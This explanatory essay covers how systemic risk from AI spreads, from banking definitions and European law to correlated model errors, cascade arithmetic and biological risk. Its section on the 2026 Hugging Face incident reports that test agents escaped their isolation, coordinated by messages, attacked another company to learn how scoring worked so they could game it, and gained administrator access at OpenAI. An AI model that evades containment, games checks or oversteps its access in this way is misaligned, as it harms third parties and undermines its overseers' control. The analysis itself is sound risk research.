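# Whether global systemic risk from AI can be governed, and what governing it would require

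## What global systemic risk means

Global systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one place spreads through the connections between societies and causes a breakdown in functions most people depend on, such as food supply, payments, electricity and medical care. These connections form a worldwide network that carries goods, money, information and people. Economists first developed the idea of systemic risk for banks. Researchers on disasters, climate and infrastructure later adopted it, and in recent years it has entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

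AI raises concerns about systemic risk for two reasons. Companies build many products on a small number of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, so a flaw in one model can affect all the products built on it at once. The most capable current models, called frontier models, may also give people dangerous skills they lacked before, for instance in biology or in breaking into computers. Whether rules can control these dangers depends partly on what lawmakers take "systemic" to mean, and the meaning has changed several times since the term was borrowed from banking and applied to AI.

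### From banking to the global system

Kaufman and Scott's *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (2003) contains the definition of systemic risk that later authors quote most: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The visible sign is that many parts fail together. Kaufman and Scott found three uses of the term in the literature. Some authors meant a big shock that hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. Others meant a chain reaction, in which one bank fails and cannot pay a second, which then fails too and may bring down a third. Others meant a common shock, in which one bank reports heavy losses, and depositors and lenders pull their money out of every bank that seems to hold similar investments, before they know whether those banks are in trouble.

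Suppose bank B has lent bank A an amount *E*, and A's failure costs B a share *λ* of the loan. B has capital *K*, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If *λE* is smaller than *K*, B survives and the chain reaction stops there. If *λE* is larger, B fails too, and B's own lenders take losses. With a loan of 100 million dollars and capital of 30 million, B fails if it loses 40 per cent of the loan, but stays solvent, though weakened, if it loses 5 per cent. A long chain of failures therefore happens only if each lender in turn has too little capital to absorb its loss.

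Kaufman and Scott found hardly any such chains of bank failures in the American record. They report a simulation, based on interbank lending in early 1998, in which the largest borrower fails and its lenders lose 40 per cent of what it owes them. Between two and six other banks then fail, which together hold less than 1 per cent of the industry's assets. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, no other bank fails. In real crises, trouble spread almost only to banks with similar investments that the same shock had hit. Both the data and the conclusion predate the 2008 financial crisis, so they hold for the banks of that time. The distinction between failures that spread from bank to bank and failures caused by a shared shock is still useful, and it matters for AI. Two companies that rely on the same AI model are like two banks with the same investments, because both can fail on the same day even though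 neither owes the other anything. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

As the American mortgage crisis spread, the law professor Steven Schwarcz took up the chain reaction again. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compared several definitions then in use and found them at odds over what starts the process (any event, a modest shock, one firm's default) and over what counts as its result. They had in common only a trigger and a chain of bad economic consequences after it. (The phrase "a series of successive losses along a chain", which later writers often credit to him, is one he quotes from an earlier article by Kaufman.)

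Schwarcz's own definition covers chains of failures among markets as well as banks, and it measures harm by the cost and availability of capital. His main example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that came close to default in 1998. The US Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of the fund's debts because it feared that the fund's trading partners would rush to close their positions and freeze several markets. Schwarcz explains that the danger persists because no market participant has enough reason to limit its own risks for the sake of everyone else, so without regulation each takes more risk than is good for the whole.

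The idea of systemic risk had moved beyond finance five years earlier. *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, called a risk systemic if it affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. According to *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System*, an essay in the magazine Limn, the report was prompted by a run of events that included severe storms, mad cow disease, large blackouts and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The OECD's definition included services that keep people alive, which the banking literature had left out. It also left out how a risk spreads, so a risk could count as systemic if it affected a health system without spreading any further.

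*The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), by Miguel Centeno and colleagues, defines the global system as a set of tightly coupled interactions that keep information, capital, goods, services and people flowing. It draws on case studies of trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. On this view, the network that joins sectors and countries can itself break down, and a failure that begins in one sector can spread to another. From here on, "global systemic risk" means the risk of such a breakdown.

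### Feedback, hazard and vulnerability

The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, helps explain the vocabulary of systemic risk. That April, the volcano sent fine ash across the air routes of northern Europe. Ash can stop a jet engine, so aviation authorities closed most of the region's airspace for about six days, and airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights. Kenyan growers threw away flowers they could not fly to Europe, and some car makers halted assembly lines because they lacked parts.

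A hazard is the harmful event, in this case the ash. Exposure is who or what lies in its path, here the flights and their passengers and cargo. Vulnerability is how badly those in its path would suffer from it. A grower who sells only to Europe and whose roses wilt within days is highly vulnerable to closed airspace, unlike a firm that ships steel by sea. The losses in Kenya depended on all three, so someone who had studied only the volcano could not have predicted them.

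They would have needed to study air transport and trade as a complex adaptive system, meaning a system of many parts that react to their surroundings and to one another, producing overall patterns that nobody could infer from the parts. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can work out from its components what it will do. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, and counts ecosystems, economies, food systems and the global system as a whole among the complex adaptive systems. In such systems a small change can have a large effect, and a large change can have a small one.

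Much of this comes from feedback, which occurs when the state of a system affects that same state. Negative feedback dampens a change. When airlines cancelled flights in 2010, travellers turned to trains and ferries, so some of the traffic continued. Positive feedback, which is not necessarily good, enlarges a change. The cancelled flights left aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, which forced more cancellations after the airspace had reopened. Arnscheidt and colleagues give a more serious example. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own consumers, and the restrictions usually push world prices higher still.

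Connections between the parts of a system can reduce risk or increase it. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade affects countries similarly. Imports can make up for a bad harvest at home, unless the disturbance is large enough to reach the suppliers as well. Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep or recover its essential functions. More connections may raise resilience against common small shocks and lower it against rare large ones. This is awkward for regulators because they see the benefit every year but rarely see the harm.

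### How harm arises and how large it is

Writers often discuss systemic risk together with global catastrophic risk, but the first term describes how harm arises and the second describes how large it is. Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale, and suggest the death of 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people today, as a rough benchmark. The ash cloud and the 2008 financial crisis were both systemic but came nowhere near that scale. A large asteroid could kill that many people even if trade and finance had no prior weakness.

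Even then, the number of deaths would depend on whether food and other supplies held out afterwards. This dependence connects the concepts, and Arnscheidt and colleagues built their framework around it. They object that much earlier work treated lists of hazards as lists of risks. In their account, a global catastrophe results from hazards that strike a vulnerable system and from amplification, the process by which the damage grows far beyond the direct impact. For example, the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and that one stuck ship cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Their example of amplification on a catastrophic scale is a nuclear war that cools the climate, so that far more people starve than the explosions kill.

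Global systemic risk can also be latent, meaning that it lies dormant until conditions change. For instance, if governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then had to stop suddenly, the suppressed warming would arrive quickly. Latent risk also covers what follows a catastrophe. Survivors who had lost advanced technology might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the easily reached fuels.

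Many of the hazards in this framework come from inside the global system. Climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI are products of human activity, and companies and states keep producing them because they benefit, or seem to benefit, from doing so. This extends Schwarcz's argument about banks to the whole world. According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, the system also becomes more vulnerable from within, through closer connections, less diversity and heavier dependence on technology that no single person understands. For example, the yearly number of air passengers doubled from two to four billion between 2000 and 2019, and any of them can carry a new disease.

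Under this framework, an AI system can contribute to a catastrophe without being able to destroy anything by itself. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes well before it matches human abilities in general, through economic and social disruption or in combination with biological and nuclear dangers. Their article is a review and contains no new data. It shows that such a path makes sense but does not establish how likely it is. They also admit that talk of "the system" can hide the companies and governments whose decisions create the hazards, and those are the parties a regulator can address.

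### The term in European law

European lawmakers have written systemic risk into two laws on digital technology, and given it a different meaning in each. The Digital Services Act of 2022 governs online platforms. Its Article 34 obliges the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, and lists what they must look at:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
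- effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
- effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

There is no definition behind the list, and the list is open to additions.

The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) by three elements. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies that build on it and then to their customers. Developers whose models carry such a risk have extra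 duties, and regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense is thus narrower than the general concept in one respect and wider in another. It is narrower because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If thousands of hospitals used the same modest, older model and it failed everywhere at once, Kaufman and Scott would have recognised a systemic failure, but the risk would hardly be specific to frontier capabilities. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this requirement a conceptual error. After considering several readings of "specific", they reluctantly conclude that a risk qualifies only if the newest models make it markedly greater than older ones do. Help with chemical or biological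 weapons would qualify if frontier models raised attackers' chance of success significantly more than older models did. Oddly, a model can therefore drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one, even though neither the first model nor its use has changed.

The definition is wider because it requires spread along the value chain but does not require any system to break down. Lawmakers do mention a cascade in the older sense in Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, where they describe a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or field of activity. They put it at the end of a long list, after disinformation, bias and AI models that copy themselves.

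The legal sense of systemic risk can cover a wide range of harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to map them, adopts the AI Act's definition and notes that it differs from the usage in finance. Drawing on 86 documents selected from 1,781, it lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, warfare, concentration of power, discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. The list is broad partly because the search terms included "societal impact" and "existential risk" alongside "systemic risk". The paper records the risks academics had described without judging whether they were plausible. It is useful as an inventory of concerns, but it does not show regulators which of the 13 would spread from one sector to the next.

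### Is the concept too vague to regulate by?

Some critics doubt that a concept with so many meanings can be a basis for rules. This complaint is older than the AI debate. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the Stanford economist John Taylor asked whether regulators could use the term to decide in advance which firms would do significant economic damage if they failed. He found it as "vague and amorphous" as it had been when Kaufman and Scott wrote about it six years earlier.

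Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) showed in *Things are different today* that two definitions of systemic risk are too loose. Kaufman and Scott's definition also fits the death of an animal, the bankruptcy of a single firm and the lighting of a match, because in each case an entire system breaks down as most of its parts fail together. The OECD's definition does not specify how large the impact must be or how far society must depend on the system. Renn and colleagues preferred to start from clear examples, such as the financial crisis and climate change, and describe what they share. These risks are global, their causes are closely intertwined, their effects are out of proportion to their causes and may involve unknown tipping points, and more than one future remains possible.

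The definition of systemic risk matters because it can make an intervention look legitimate or illegitimate. Hacker and colleagues report several objections to the two European laws. One is that a list without a definition leaves the meaning of systemic risk to political pressure and to bargaining between platforms and officials. Another is that experts from different disciplines can describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled method for choosing between them. Some critics also suspect that the duties create an appearance of control while nobody has settled what the risk is.

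Hacker and colleagues reply with four criteria, which they drew from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is scale: the harm affects large parts of a system. There must also be collective harm, a loss to institutions or society that exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer. The harm may be irreversible. And there is complexity, meaning connections through which damage can spread in ways that nobody can fully predict. (They also distinguish four levels at which AI failures can occur, from a single model to its use in public institutions.)

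Hacker and colleagues apply the criteria to "hallucinations", false statements that an AI model presents as fact. A wrong birthday is a local error. ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children did him serious harm, but as an exceptional case it would not be systemic. They consider the criteria met if models produce plausible falsehoods on such a scale that people stop trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court.

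These criteria exclude the match and the bankrupt firm because both fail the test of scale. They are less helpful in contested cases. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and find all three systemic. They argue that environmental damage spreads because a hotter climate raises data centres' cooling needs and so their demand for energy, but they do not estimate how strong this effect is. The criteria also do not specify how many people must be affected, how irreversible the harm must be or how dense the connections must be. Two honest regulators could therefore apply them to the same model and disagree, so Taylor's question about what to decide in advance remains open.

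Another of their proposals is a more promising answer. It separates the concept of systemic risk from the conditions under which duties apply. Lawmakers could describe systemic risk broadly, then limit the duties to certain models by a plain number, such as a test score or the size of the company, and say openly that they chose the number for practical reasons. Banking regulators already do this. Under the international Basel III rules, they can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy, as Renn and colleagues describe. Regulators can apply that rule without agreeing on what systemic risk is. The objection that the concept is vague is therefore strong against a law that requires companies to assess "systemic risk" and leaves the rest to them, but much weaker against a law whose drafters use the concept to choose what to measure. The drawback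 is that a measurable proxy can miss the failure it was meant to catch.

### What governance means here

Governance means the rules, institutions and regular practices people use to manage a shared concern. It includes treaties, national laws, technical standards, inspections, insurance conditions and agreed ways of sharing warnings. It does not require a world government. During the volcanic ash crisis of 2010, no single authority stood above all the parties involved. Forecasters in London issued maps of the plume under an international arrangement, each country closed its own airspace, and regulators then agreed with aircraft and engine makers on how much ash a jet could safely fly through.

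How much new governance global systemic risk requires is a separate question. Goldin and Vogel (2010) concluded after the financial crisis that neither the existing global institutions nor the planned reforms were adequate, and called for radical changes to existing institutions and for new ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues also see serious gaps, but they warn that certainty and full control are impossible in a complex system, and that any body set up to govern the system becomes part of it and could make things worse.

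## How a failure in AI spreads through connected systems

Governments and companies can try to make AI failures rarer or to keep them from spreading. To keep them from spreading, they need to know how a failure spreads, which depends on how an AI model reaches the people who rely on it. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an AI failure can become systemic: a single model that many organisations use, several models that fail alike, models inside large online platforms, and models inside institutions such as police forces and banks. There are documented cases for some of these levels and only plausible reasoning for others.

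### One model used everywhere

Suppose several companies sell hospitals software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and all of them built it on the same general-purpose model. The developer then releases an update that makes the model underrate chest pain in women. This is a common-mode failure, because every hospital receives the fault at the same time through its software supplier. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a leading language model's biased outputs distort hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts all at once.

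Failures in ordinary software have already spread across many organizations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries lost systems on the same day. A fault in an AI model may last longer, because a wrong urgency score, for example, looks like a correct one and is harder to notice than a crashed computer.

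If twenty hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance of a model failure on any given day, the expected number of failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day, whether they use separate models or share one. If the separate models fail independently, at least one hospital has a failure on about 18 per cent of days (1 − 0.99²⁰), but the chance that all twenty fail on the same day is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so in practice this never happens. If the hospitals share one model, all twenty fail together on an average of one day in 100, and there are no failures on the other 99. A hospital that fails alone can send patients to its neighbours, but it can't do so when they have failed too. An administrator who looks only at the average number of failures has no reason to avoid the shared model, and may even prefer it because failures occur on fewer days.

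Most real arrangements fall between a single shared model and fully independent ones. Suppose the twenty models are different but run in the same data centre, and outages there account for a tenth of each hospital's 1 per cent daily chance of failure. The chance that all twenty fail together is then about 0.1 per cent, or roughly one day in three years. That is only ten times lower than with a single shared model, and 10³⁷ times higher than the 10⁻⁴⁰ for independent ones. Buying from different suppliers therefore gives far less protection than full independence would, unless the suppliers also differ in what they depend on.

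This calculation does not distinguish a brief glitch from a week-long outage, and it leaves out whether doctors notice the error or can work without the software. It also assumes that failures happen by chance, although an attacker who found a flaw in the shared model could choose when to exploit it. However, twenty hospitals that share a model can pay for more testing than any of them could afford alone. If better testing cut the daily chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, many hospitals would reasonably choose to share.

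To stop such a failure, a developer can release each update to a few customers first and wait before sending it to the rest, and hospitals can keep the previous version ready. A staged release works well for faults that show within hours, but poorly for the chest-pain error, which might be visible only in patient statistics collected over months.

### Different models that fail alike

Using several models instead of depending on one helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University. Two good models agree on most questions because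 both are right, so they looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

When two models both answered a Stanford question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers had allowed for shared companies and architectures, so models may make more similar mistakes as they improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9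 per cent of the cases where both erred, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they do not measure how often that happens, which the hospital example depends on. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor stand-in for real work, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the results cast doubt on a common safeguard, having a second model check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

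Researchers simulated a job market in which 20 language models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, the chance that an applicant got no interview anywhere would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If all firms used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because every firm would reject the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, but the rate was still about sixty times what independent random rankings would produce. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and competent human recruiters would have rejected them too.

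Uniformity also had a benefit in a more realistic version of the simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person. When all firms used the same model, the applicants it favoured got several offers and could choose the employer they liked best. Firms did best with the newest models, all from 2024, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate. A regulator that required firms to use different models would therefore force some of them to use worse ones.

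In financial markets, similar models can do more damage, because each sale changes the price that the other models take as input. If fifty funds use different models that learned from the same price history, a 2 per cent fall in a bond's price could lead most of the models to recommend selling. Those sales would push the price lower and prompt funds that had held on to sell too. The failure spreads through the price, even between funds that owe each other nothing. Hacker and colleagues expect this herding to amplify market swings in times of stress, but they do not estimate by how much.

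Such a fall can develop quickly even with much simpler trading programs. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Prices in a key futures market began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Enough capital also helps, because a fund that can absorb a loss does not have to sell.

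We can only infer whether newer models would behave in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of AI agents, systems that act on their own to carry out tasks, already traded assets worth millions of dollars, though such uses were still fairly rare. Language models have been found to share errors on exam questions and résumés, which makes it more plausible that they would sell in unison, but a market crash is a very different setting. Unlike hospitals, traders also have a reason to differ from one another, because a strategy that everyone follows stops being profitable. That incentive may be weakest in a crisis, when rules on losses force many funds to sell regardless of what their models recommend.

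### Models inside platforms and institutions

A fault in a model can cause harm on a mass scale when a platform distributes the model's output. On the social network X, people used the built-in AI model, Grok, to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a nearly perfect example of the risk. The model's restrictions failed, and the harm spread because the tool, its users and the audience for the images were all on the same platform. If the same restrictions had failed in a program on someone's own computer, someone would have had to find an audience for each image.

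The harm in this case is documented. A broader claim is that recommendation algorithms trained to keep people engaged also damage public debate. People click on posts that anger them, and the algorithm learns from those clicks to show them more such posts, which draw more clicks. This loop's effect on a whole democracy is hard to separate from everything else that affects politics, and Hacker and colleagues write only that it "may" erode public discourse.

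The developer can stop such a failure by blocking the output, or the platform can stop it by declining to spread it. European law makes it easy to examine the model and the platform separately and miss how they interact. Recital 118 of the AI Act lets the owners of very large platforms presume that a built-in model meets the Act's duties if they have managed its risks under the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform's assessment covers what the model and the platform do together. For example, Microsoft, whose search engine Bing has a built-in chatbot, would need to examine how often the chatbot errs, how it changes what people find, and how many people see each error.

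In an institution, an AI error can spread through authority rather than through an audience. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which police use a model to decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but 60 per cent of recorded offences come from one of them because police patrolled it more. A model that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime sends 60 per cent of officers to that district. Those officers then record about 60 per cent of the new offences, so next year's data appear to confirm the model. The error can continue for decades even though the software works as designed.

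The consequences spread outside the police force when an arrest record counts against someone who applies for a job or a loan. People cannot opt out of being policed as they can leave a social network. To break the loop, the police need information that their own patrols did not produce, such as surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime. They also need officers with the time and authority to overrule the model, which is harder to arrange if the force bought the model to save staff.

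### How far a chain of failures runs

The hospital example has no chain in it, because every hospital fails for the same reason. A cascade needs different arithmetic. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *R* failures directly, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

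At *R* = 0.5 the expected total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once *R* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a chain can continue until there is nothing left for it to break. (Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for the spread of disease.)

Under this formula, systems that look safe can be close to trouble, because the expected damage rises steeply as *R* approaches 1. An increase in *R* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times larger. This also makes the damage hardest to estimate when the danger is greatest. If an engineer can estimate *R* only to within 0.05, an estimate of 0.5 puts the expected total between 1.8 and 2.2, while an estimate of 0.9 puts it between about 7 and 20.

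Averages can also mislead. If *R* is 0.9 and follow-on failures occur at random and independently of one another, about 40 per cent of chains end with the first failure, while a minority of long chains raises the average to 10 failures. A company could therefore see several faults die out quickly and wrongly conclude that its systems were robust.

Like the hospital calculation, the formula leaves out important features of real systems. It treats all failures as equally large and assumes the system never runs out of parts that can fail. Above all, it keeps *R* constant, but in a real crisis *R* may rise as people use up their reserves of money, spare parts and staff, or fall as operators disconnect what still works. The formula also assumes a single initial failure. If twenty hospitals fail together because they share a model, and each failure causes an average of 0.9 more (*R* = 0.9), the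 expected total is 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200. A shared model and tight connections therefore multiply each other's effects, and a regulator who examined only one of them would underestimate the risk.

Nobody has a reliable value of *R* for AI agents that work together. Hammond and colleagues pointed out that developers mostly test their systems one at a time, although an error that is tolerable in one agent may grow as others act on it. They sorted failures among agents into three kinds: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The causes they list include errors that pass from agent to agent and security breaches that lead to further breaches. Their report mainly catalogues what could happen, and they call for simulations and tests to find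 out how likely it is. A large example occurred the following year, outside any planned experiment.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It reduced the safeguards for the test and intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

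The agents thus crossed from OpenAI's research systems into another company's, though no human had directed them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. On the way, they also broke into a customer's application on another cloud service.

The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some of them had no solution. A first account in Fortune (2026) described agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. After reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that an agent could pass without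 solving the task. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The failure spread quickly among agents, but the known chain of organisations it passed through was short. One agent opened a message board, more than 50 had joined within a few hours, and hundreds more followed as OpenAI launched new batches. Hammond and colleagues had warned that a group of agents might acquire dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached separately, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the rest.

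The chain stayed short partly because the agents do not appear to have altered the models and datasets that Hugging Face offers to the public. Many developers download these and build products on them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no sign of tampering with them and verified its published software as clean. If the agents had altered a popular model, the fault could have reached thousands of products in the same way as the faulty hospital update. Nothing suggests that they tried, so that longer chain is an inference. Hugging Face also noticed the intrusion within days, closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

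Luck may also have played a part. The agents' activity fell after many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

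Hugging Face's defenders also saw different products fail in the same way. They first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The team then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A defender who had arranged access to several commercial models as a precaution might have found them all unavailable for the same reason.

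The numbers may be imprecise. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the team relied on AI tools for much of the reading, and it describes those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though METR states that it withheld nothing else important to the conclusions unless the text says so. These limits affect the exact counts more than the main finding, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm the intrusion.

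### Slow accumulation of harm

The attack on Hugging Face unfolded within a week, but harm can also build up over years. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that researchers have neglected this possibility. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh's "decisive hypothesis" is that it would come as one abrupt event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people and beyond their control. Under the "accumulative hypothesis", many smaller disruptions gradually weaken societies until an event they could once have withstood causes a collapse.

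The smaller disruptions, familiar from debates about AI ethics, include manipulation, false information, discrimination, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. Suppose that years of fabricated news and fake experts teach people to distrust official announcements, but nothing collapses. Then a cyberattack contaminates a city's drinking water, and it kills more people because many residents ignore a true warning not to drink it.

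In the cascade formula, slow harm raises *R* without causing any visible failure. If *R* drifts from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years, the expected total number of failures from the same initial shock rises from 2 to 10. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a similar sequence using terms from earlier research on global crises. A "long fuse big bang" is a stress that builds slowly and then has a sudden effect, and a "ramifying cascade" is a failure that branches out through a network. The two can interact, so sudden and gradual harm are often connected.

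The evidence for the accumulative hypothesis is weaker at each step. Discrimination, fabricated content and intrusions by AI agents have all been documented. It is plausible that such harms add up and weaken institutions, but this is hard to measure because trust and political stability have many causes besides AI. No one has observed the last step, in which a modest shock causes a weakened world to collapse beyond recovery. Kasirzadeh supports this step by analysing how social systems depend on one another, but leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine. Without those thresholds the hypothesis is difficult to test, since a society that has not collapsed may be resilient or may be close to the threshold.

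Small failures can also make a system stronger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, and airlines and hospitals can learn from a bad software update. Resilience rises over time if organisations repair weaknesses faster than new ones appear, and falls if they repair them more slowly. A regulator who requires companies to report only large incidents will learn little about either rate, because most of the relevant failures are too small to qualify.

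## How AI changes biological risk

Biology is the standard example of how AI could contribute to a global hazard. Organisations can learn from failures that stay small, but an outbreak of contagious disease may grow as infected people travel and pass it on. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, chemical weapons harm the people they reach, often within seconds or minutes, whereas the effects of biological weapons may take days or weeks to appear and are hard to predict if the disease spreads from person to person.

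Suppose each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days. A single case would lead to about a million new cases (2²⁰) in the twentieth round, 100 days later. Starting with ten cases would bring the outbreak to that size only about 17 days sooner. The harm therefore depends much more on how the disease spreads than on the size of the initial act, so one person or one accident could have a worldwide effect. In the cascade formula, *R* is 2 in this example, and the outbreak shrinks only when immunity, caution or medical measures bring *R* below 1. Many real outbreaks also die out by chance after a few cases.

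### From intention to outbreak

A person who wanted to spread a disease would have to acquire knowledge and materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen. AI might help at several of these stages, and each stage has some controls.

| Stage | How AI might help | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Chatbots explain technical literature to people without training | Developers' safeguards, limits on who may use a model |
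| Materials | Design tools propose genetic sequences that checks may not recognise | Screening of DNA orders and customers |
| Laboratory work | Models suggest why an experiment failed | Rules on high-risk research, laboratory safety officers |
| Release | Little public evidence | Police and intelligence work, an international ban |
| Spread | Design tools might in principle change how an agent behaves | Outbreak detection, vaccines and treatment |

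An attempt has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose an untrained person has a one in ten chance at each of three stages, or one in 1,000 overall. If AI removed all difficulty at one stage, the overall chance would rise to one in 100. If it only doubled the chance at each stage, the overall chance would rise eightfold, to one in 125. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores repeated attempts. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that no single safeguard can prevent misuse. It recommends several layers, from restricted access and screening to detection and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

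On 20 July 2026, the White House issued a policy on laboratory research that limits federal funding for experiments likely to make a pathogen, an organism that causes disease, more dangerous. It also covers some research abroad. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the White House acknowledges in the policy that only new legislation could stop all such work, including privately funded work. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons wherever its members have authority, but it has no inspection system like the one for chemical weapons.

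### Chatbots, design tools and their users

General chatbots and biological design tools raise different concerns. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so it may help people who lack training. A design tool learns from genetic or protein data and proposes new sequences. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such tools to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Users still have to know what to ask for, then make and test the result, so for now design tools mainly help trained teams. That could change if chatbots could operate these tools for novices.

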